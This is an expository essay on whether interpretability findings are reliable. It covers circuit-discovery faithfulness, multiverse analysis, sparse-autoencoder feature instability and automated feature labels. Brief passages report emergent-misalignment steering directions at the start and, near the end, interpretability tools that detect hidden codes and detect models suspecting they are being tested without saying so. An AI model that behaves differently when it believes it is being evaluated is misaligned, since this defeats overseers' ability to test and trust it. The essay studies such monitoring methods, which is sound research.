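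Removing something from a model tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests both for a group of directions that may explain why training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. The researchers fixed the directions before they trained any misbehaving models, and used random directions as a control for each test. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the dose increased, while a random vector of the same size produced none. At the highest of these doses, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight questions. The directions can therefore cause misalignment when added, but this test may overstate how much they contribute to it in a fine-tuned model.

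Testing necessity as well as sufficiency rules out a purely dormant direction. Pushing the model along such a direction changes the output, but removing it does nothing because its value is normally zero. The illusory direction in the three-number network still passes both tests. Patching along it transfers the input perfectly, and removing it when the input is 1 changes the three numbers to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and reduces the output to 0. The two tests are not independent, because removal disturbs the dormant number just as patching does.

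A component that the model uses can also fail a necessity test because a backup takes over. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore say that claims of necessity and sufficiency hold only for the interventions and contexts a study has tested.

Checks on the natural pathway test whether the model uses a direction without intervention. Makelov and colleagues examined which parts of the model write to their trained residual stream direction on ordinary prompts. Only the S-Inhibition heads' output along it depended on the order of the names, as the published circuit predicts. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. By contrast, the layer-8 MLP's output contained little information about the order of the names until the researchers patched it.

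These checks rule out dormant routes better than the other tests do, but they require knowledge of the rest of the circuit. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so Wang and colleagues had to define "disconnected" as having no effect on the three Name Mover heads. If they had picked the wrong heads, that definition would have been wrong too. A direction can also pass the checks with the wrong label. If two properties always occur together in the test prompts, the model may write and read one of them while the researcher names the other.

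## How the analyst's choices change the circuit that is found

Finding a circuit takes a series of decisions, which researchers make differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared how seven earlier studies removed parts of a model to find or test a circuit, and no two did it the same way. The table lists the main decisions.

| Choice | Options in published work |
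|---|---|
| Parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or SAE features |
| Objective | The quantity by which the search ranks parts or edges |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single edges, or whole paths; at every token or only at some |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, random noise, or the activation from another prompt |
| Altered prompt | Change the repeated name, change all the names, or add noise |
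| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, or distance from the model's full output |
| Threshold | How large an effect must be to count, or how well the circuit must score |
| Prompts | The wording of the templates and the sample drawn from them |

In psychology, Simmons and colleagues could show how much a few such liberties raise the false-positive rate, $\alpha$, because they knew the rate without them. In circuit discovery, nobody knows the baseline $\alpha$. Researchers have instead measured how much the results change when they change one or more choices.

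### Noise, swapped names and negative heads

Activation patching requires an altered prompt, which researchers make either by swapping the key word for a similar one or by adding random noise to its embedding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods. Earlier work using noise had found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLPs. With noise, the MLPs' measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swaps the peak almost disappeared. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

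They then looked for the heads that GPT-2 small uses in the Mary-and-John task, altering the second "John" by either swapping it or adding noise to it. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they scored the model by the probability of the right name, swapping found one of the three Name Movers, neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Noise found no Name Movers, one Duplicate Token Head and two S-Inhibition Heads. Every head that either method found belongs to the published circuit, so the choice mostly affected how many of the circuit's heads were found. But it also affected how head 0.10 appeared, since this head helps with the task but looked harmful under noise.

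There is decent evidence that noise is the worse option here, as it apparently broke the mechanism the researchers were trying to trace. The Name Movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' activations repaired the output fully after a swap but only about halfway after noise.

The choice of metric can hide heads that make the right answer less likely. After a swap, the right name has an average probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower the average by more than that. The cutoff for calling a head harmful was a fall of 0.027, so head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover that lowered the probability by 0.022, went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and the head was detected when that metric was used.

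Researchers also have to choose which name to alter. Changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three Name Movers with almost every technique, but changing the second "John" missed most of them. Both choices are valid, but the first traces the names themselves and the second traces the signal about which name is repeated.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues kept the published Mary-and-John circuit fixed and changed only the test. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and reported a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the individual connections outside the circuit, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because the published explanation names specific connections at specific tokens,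 so replacing connections is the most direct test of it. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did replacing activations at every token. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts also vary widely, so the circuit's average partly reflects overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

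Some of these disagreements arise because the analysts are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer compiled from known code to report what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies an attention head with each token's position and nothing else that the head uses. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing and makes the connection look useless, whereas setting it to zero destroys the position information and makes the connection look essential. An earlier paper had tested three search methods that swap in activations from other prompts, but had scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation. All three seemed to fall short, although they scored perfectly against the correct circuit for swapped activations.

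The choice of replacement also changes the circuit found when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting the outputs of attention heads to zero gives a circuit that includes whatever makes the model write a name at all. Replacing those outputs with their average over similar sentences leaves that part intact and isolates the choice between names. A claim about "the circuit for the task" is therefore incomplete unless the researchers state what they replaced and with what.

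### Different prompts from the same source

Differences caused by the choice of sample are harder to explain as answers to different questions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. Most search programs use a faster estimate based on gradients, and for this estimate the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

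To see how this affects whole circuits, they reran the search on 100 sets of prompts drawn with replacement from the original set. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 for the resampled sets across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share 72% of their edges. The average was 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased ones, although paraphrasing covered only two of the tasks. A resampled set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so the 0.561 figure partly reflects smaller effective samples.

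Changing the method had larger effects. For the Mary-and-John task in a Llama model with a billion weights, one variant of the search found a circuit that overlapped by only 7% with the most typical circuit. But the seven circuits compared had only 3 to 12 edges each, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. All of them would have failed an ordinary faithfulness test, so the differences between them are weak evidence about published circuits.

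Méloux and colleagues point out that instability does not prove that several explanations fit equally well, because better methods or more data might remove it. There is evidence that they can. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a modified search that finds more consistent circuits across resampled prompts, at about the same faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so some of the variation comes from mixing templates. In image classifiers, the procedure in *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits with overlaps above 0.95 between runs with different random seeds.

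A search can return nearly the same circuit on every run and still be arbitrary, because it may break near-ties the same way each time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a search designed to avoid circuits it has already found keeps finding faithful circuits with little in common. *CircuitKIT* tested twelve circuits that were stable across random seeds, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92. All twelve scored at least 0.91 when the rest of the model received activations from other prompts, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when the rest was set to zero.

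### 15,840 specifications for one task

*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Mahale, varies seven of the analyst's choices together. It starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. For circuits to serve as evidence in that documentation, two competent analysts who study the same system should describe it in compatible ways.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, took every analysis option from a published implementation, and registered the plan before the main run. The plan combined seven objectives, seven ablation methods, up to four kinds of altered prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two wordings and five samples, which gave 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, leaving 15,840 specifications.

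Comparing statements requires a rule for turning a circuit into one. Mahale wrote a fixed program for this, because a language model would have added variation of its own. In the main version, the program reports which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and how widely it spreads over the model (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random disagree:

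$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give statement $c$, and $N = 7{,}561$ is the number that give any statement. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", from 41.1% of specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

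Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if nearly all defensible specifications lead to it. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of them would have to agree. The 41.1% is far below that, and even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, reached only 72.9%. The rule spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct, but someone must still decide which are defensible, and a company could pass by declaring a short list. A false statement could also pass if every method made the same error.

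Standardising one choice at a time helped less than one might hope.

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording | 72.3% |
| Altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, and the statement mentions only layers | 27.1% |

No circuit met the threshold in 52.3% of the specifications, so these gave no statement. Only 0.3% of specifications failed in this way when the metric was comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, but 77.9% failed when it was sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%, and a different threshold rule could have produced a different flip rate. The failures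 also don't count as disagreement, although an analyst with those settings would have reported no circuit where another analyst reported one.

### Why circuit size matters so much

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges by the Jaccard measure, mostly because the circuits differed so much in size. Size is an outcome of the search and not one of the seven choices. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and two circuits at those extremes can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if one lies entirely inside the other. Based on the published counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs, which by itself limits the overlap in those pairs to 4%.

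Size also accounts for much of the conflict between early and late layers. Every circuit with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model, led to the same statement. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because the only other statement common enough to cover all 2,067 of these circuits was "late layers, sparse", which can't describe a circuit that large. So about two thirds of the specifications behind "early layers, distributed", the most common statement, barely narrowed the model down.

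The comparison with random circuits shows why circuits must be compared at the same size. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. Pooled across sizes, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, which made the discovered circuits look less consistent than chance, but the result changes when the circuits are broken down by size.

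| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. These large sets made the random circuits look consistent as a group. If we compare only circuits of equal size, the flip rate is 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The discovered circuits have a lower flip rate than random ones at 200 edges or fewer, but a higher one from 500 to 2,000 edges, where the random circuits agree almost perfectly even though they explain nothing.

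The 27.5% average includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which never disagree with others of the same size. Without them, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 45%.

These results come from one small model and one task. A larger model has more places where a circuit could be, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the flip rate. Mahale has registered a smaller version of the study on a Pythia model. The grid also covers only the options in one software library and gives every specification equal weight, even those researchers rarely use. Psychologists call this kind of study a multiverse analysis, and *IPMAN* (2026) notes that scholars tend to warn against treating the spread of results as an estimate of the quantity under study.

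A list of seven choices may also miss much of what makes real analysts differ. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which many teams of social scientists worked on the same question. The differences the organisers could identify between teams explained 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### Do different circuits perform the same computation?

Differences between two circuits' edges may not matter much if both circuits carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues make the best case for this with 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. They ran the search on three separate samples for each group of tokens. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a group. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on test prompts from the other samples as on those from its own.

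They also took the edges that the search had selected for only one group and added them to a core of edges common to all groups. The average gain on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own group, depending on the model. If edges selected only for rare tokens, for example, did something special for those tokens, they should have helped mainly with them. In the small models trained to use two separate rules, this percentage was about −6%. Adding equal numbers of random edges helped very little.

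Mahale anticipated this objection and measured function in another way, by asking whether two circuits get the same individual prompts right. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of prompts even if their errors are unrelated ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

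But a kappa near zero does not prove that two circuits compute different things. In all but the smallest model in the copying study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same token group and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different groups. The circuits from the same group came from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, and Bayat Makou and colleagues have good evidence that they compute the same thing.

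Oddly, circuits from the same group agree less than circuits from different groups, possibly because circuits from the same group come from different samples, which have different test prompts. If each circuit is scored on its own prompts, kappa will be close to zero whatever the circuits compute. The same could happen in Mahale's study, where the random seed determines which prompts the analysis uses.

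The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the search method fixed and changed the tokens, and in every model but the smallest, all circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method, and accuracy was as low as 51% at one circuit size. Circuits that barely do the task can't share the mechanism for doing it. One good method probably finds many versions of the same computation, while a wide range of methods also finds circuits that no longer perform that computation. Running the transfer tests on the more accurate of Mahale's circuits would check this directly.

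Bayat Makou and colleagues' own results also depend on which connections they kept and which search method they used. For their main results, they kept only the connections that the search had selected. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, as is more common, the accuracy of the common core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, circuits found by their main search method were right 88% of the time, while circuits of the same size found by a popular gradient-based method were right 2% of the time.

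Their finding defends claims about what a model computes better than claims about where in the model the computation happens. The claim that the model copies the token that followed the earlier occurrence could be true of all 75 circuits, but the claim that "these edges, and no others, do the copying" would be false of nearly all of them. Mahale's statements are about location, so this defence helps them least.

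### From many attempts to a false-positive rate

An analyst who can choose among many specifications can also try several and report one that works. As with competing teams that publicise only their successes, the chance that a false explanation passes at least one of $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

With an $\alpha$ of 5%, the chance that a false explanation passes at least one of several independent attempts is 23% for five attempts and 64% for twenty. With an $\alpha$ of 30%, it is 83% for five. Repeated attempts also make true explanations more likely to pass, but by less, because their chance of passing starts higher. With power of 80% and an $\alpha$ of 5%, five attempts reduce the likelihood ratio from 16 to 4.4. If the prior odds are 0.1, the PPV falls from 0.62 to 0.31.

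Attempts on the same model with similar prompts are not fully independent. If specifications tend to pass and fail together, the chance that at least one passes a false explanation is lower than the formula gives. If they always agree, that chance stays at $\alpha$ however many the analyst tries. We would need to run many specifications on explanations known to be false to learn where circuit discovery lies between independence and complete agreement. Mahale's grid shows that the specifications are far from identical, but not how often they pass the same false explanation.

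The bias term, $u$, depends on how many specifications people try and which results they publish. The flip rate of 73.2% measures only the opportunity for bias, so using it as a value for $u$ would be a mistake. For false explanations, trying up to five specifications with an $\alpha$ of 5% corresponds to a $u$ of $1-0.95^4$, or 0.19, regardless of how often the resulting statements differ.

Suppose every analyst picked one of Mahale's 7,561 successful specifications at random and reported the result. With no selective reporting, $u$ would be zero. But if only one of early, middle and late layers can be the right answer, at most 47.9% of the reports could be right, because the most common answer has only that share. The errors would come from a high $\alpha$. Now suppose all analysts expected to find the behaviour in late layers and kept changing their settings until they did. Their reports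 would agree perfectly, but $u$ could be very high.

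## Whether learned features recur and whether their descriptions are true

Researchers often describe circuits as sets of SAE features instead of attention heads. This adds another source of variation, because the features come from training the SAE. A claim that a model has a feature for coffee is true only if the feature is a real unit of the model and "coffee" describes it correctly.

### Two dictionaries from the same activations

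An SAE starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If a model has a definite list of features and SAEs find them, a new seed should change the order of the dictionary but not its contents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds.

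Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rewritten activation. The usual way to compare two directions $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 features in an SAE for a small Pythia model were shared, and 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in an SAE for the larger Llama 3 8B.

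Perhaps a model has far more features than one SAE can hold, and each run finds a different sample of them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the features in one were missing from the other eight. If all the real features were equally easy to find, and any other run had a 42% chance of finding each one, only about 1% would be missing ($0.58^8$). So some features turn up in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

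The overlap between SAEs' features also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs, an older type, are trained with a penalty on the total activity of their features. TopK SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the most active features at each token, which lets them reconstruct activations more accurately. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared. SAEs with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

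### What counts as the same feature

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity between −0.07 and 0.07, so almost no pair would reach 0.7 by chance. But features with a similarity of 0.7 are still far from identical, and two features that both match a third at 0.7 can be at right angles to each other.

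Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the standard matters. They trained SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B on between 5 million and 50 million tokens, and matched their features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that spreads its limit over many tokens.)

| SAE type | Training tokens | Both pairings pick the same partner | Same partner, and similarity above 0.7 |
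|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The smallest BatchTopK run recovered two thirds of the reference features under one standard and almost none under the other. More training data increased recovery under both. But the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found any particular set of features.

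Even the looser figures may overstate how often features recur. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones, which would explain some of the agreement. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed.

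Researchers also choose different similarity thresholds for counting features as matched. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, after some exploratory analysis. In the smallest BatchTopK run of Ghosh and colleagues, the average similarity between matched decoder directions was 0.454, which would pass at 0.4 and fail at 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of thresholds and found that stricter ones made features look less stable in every type of SAE but did not change how the types ranked. It is therefore safer to compare SAEs than to rely on any single percentage of matched features.

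### Features that split and combine

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features too. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Such splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only described the same things in more detail.

Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss information that larger ones capture by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it worsens the reconstruction, the feature duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents. They found many features of both kinds across eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features, so the smaller SAEs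 had missed some information entirely.

A different problem with the larger dictionaries is that they can merge features the network represents separately. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn these six features and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though the network has only six parts. To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

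This limits what we can learn from recurrence. The pressure to combine features is the same in every run, so a "blue square" feature might appear under every seed even if the network never treats blue squares as a unit. A real but rare feature might appear in only a few runs. Leask and colleagues doubt that a larger SAE will ever produce the one correct list of features, and suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

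### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The average feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Paulo and Belrose found a lower figure, 42%, partly because they used a larger dictionary and required the encoder directions to match as well. About 52% of Gerasimov and colleagues' features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on more text reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

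Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, and GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

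Most of the stable features disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, but descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence is therefore better than description scores at distinguishing what a model has learned from what any network would show.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Suppose a model uses a plane of directions, none of which is special. Every SAE could find the plane, but each would learn different features within it. In a toy dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, while features in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing.

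The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut, because the unstable features there spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which is not a small region. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on other runs, which is better evidence and suggests that the region recurs. A claim about an unstable feature might therefore hold for the region, but not for that one direction.

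### Why the most important features can be the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, features with large effects were less likely to recur in another run than randomly chosen features, so researchers can't avoid the problem by studying only features with large effects. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

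Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, often at the first token. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer's activations. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions. Both solutions reconstruct it equally well, so each training run learns its own set of features. Removing one feature from a set that depends on cancellation disrupts the cancellation and damages the model. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the main direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. A large effect here therefore reflects how the SAE reconstructs the direction and is little evidence of the feature's role in the model.

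These features make up only about 1% of each dictionary, so Gerasimov and colleagues could sample features at random and still find that stable ones matter more. But researchers who build circuits often start from the features with the largest effects, so they are unusually likely to pick features from this 1%.

To correct this, Delisle and Tan removed the main direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that matched another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Over whole dictionaries, however, the share remained between 44% and 68%. If we count a feature as real only when it recurs in another run, the PPV for features picked at random from these dictionaries can't exceed 68%, even if every description is perfect.

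### How automated labels get their scores

Each dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so researchers mostly use language models to write the descriptions. One model writes a description, and a second model uses it to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The description's score measures how accurate those predictions are.

The score depends heavily on which new texts we give the second model. Suppose a feature responds only to citations of court cases but is labeled "legal text". The feature is active in 0.1% of documents, and 2% of documents are legal. If we test the label on 100 documents where the feature is active and 100 random ones where it isn't, about two of the random ones will be legal, so the label will be right about 99% of the time, even though only one legal document in 20 activates the feature. Adding many legal documents that don't cite court cases would expose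 the mistake, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including hard negatives like these.

If all the test texts are chosen at random, they may also contain nothing that activates the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case it can't test a description that mentions only Socrates.

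Average scores also count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang studied hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to total activity had worse descriptions and more near-duplicates than the rest. Someone who reads only the most active features on a prompt will therefore get less reliable descriptions than the average score suggests.

A feature's description can score well even when the feature doesn't recur under another seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's features scored 0.91 with a description about definite articles and other formal legal language. The feature paired with it under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

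### Labels that fit too little or too much

Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. A neuron's top sentences suggested a clear concept in one dataset but a different concept in another. Each label fit the top sentences it was based on but misdescribed the neuron as a whole.

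In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They measured each description's precision, the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, and its recall, the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model used them to process the described concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

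A description can also be accurate and still fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 SAE features that human experts had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in different layers and parts of the two models. The experts' notes show that these features differ. For example, some respond mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and another predicts the words "are" and "were".

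The usual score can't detect this, because it tests each description against one feature at a time. McCann proposes testing it against similar features as well. The second model would see one text that activates only the described feature and another that activates only a similar one, and use the description to tell which is which. If a label like "plural nouns" fitted both features equally well, the model could only guess. McCann has not yet run this test.

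The 82% is probably too high for a typical dictionary. The labels came from a project on circuits, and most of the common ones concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so these features were more alike than a random sample would be. McCann argues that automated labeling will give different features the same label even more often, but this is untested. A shared label can still be true. All 101 features could respond to plural nouns, though at most one per model could be "the model's feature for plural nouns".

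### Describing activations without a dictionary

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for explaining activations without a dictionary. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

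This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. This keeps the text readable but could also teach the system to write plausible guesses.

They checked the explanations in several ways:

- **Known answers.** In five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, the explanations became more informative during training. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task.
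- **Hidden codes.** Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the system was probably not relying on a private code.
- **Other methods.** The explanations generally agreed with SAE features, although they were often more specific, which makes the comparison difficult.
- **Facts about the input.** The explanations made a substantial number of false claims about the text that the model had just read, and further training did not reduce them.

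The last check is the most worrying because false statements about the model's thinking are harder to catch than false statements about the input. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. An explanation can evidently support a good reconstruction even when many of its details are wrong.

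Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model by editing explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time. They acknowledge that the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely.

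Another experiment gives better evidence, because its edit did not supply the answer. The prompt contained an instruction to give an odd number and code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common than adding a random vector did. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

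They also used the explanations to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. They read explanations at 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. If one explanation in a thousand falsely mentioned a test, this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts, so a comparison group is essential. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they flagged two, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. These are successful predictions about something nobody can observe directly, but they show only that the measure moves in the right direction, not how often an individual explanation is right.

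### Coffee and coffins

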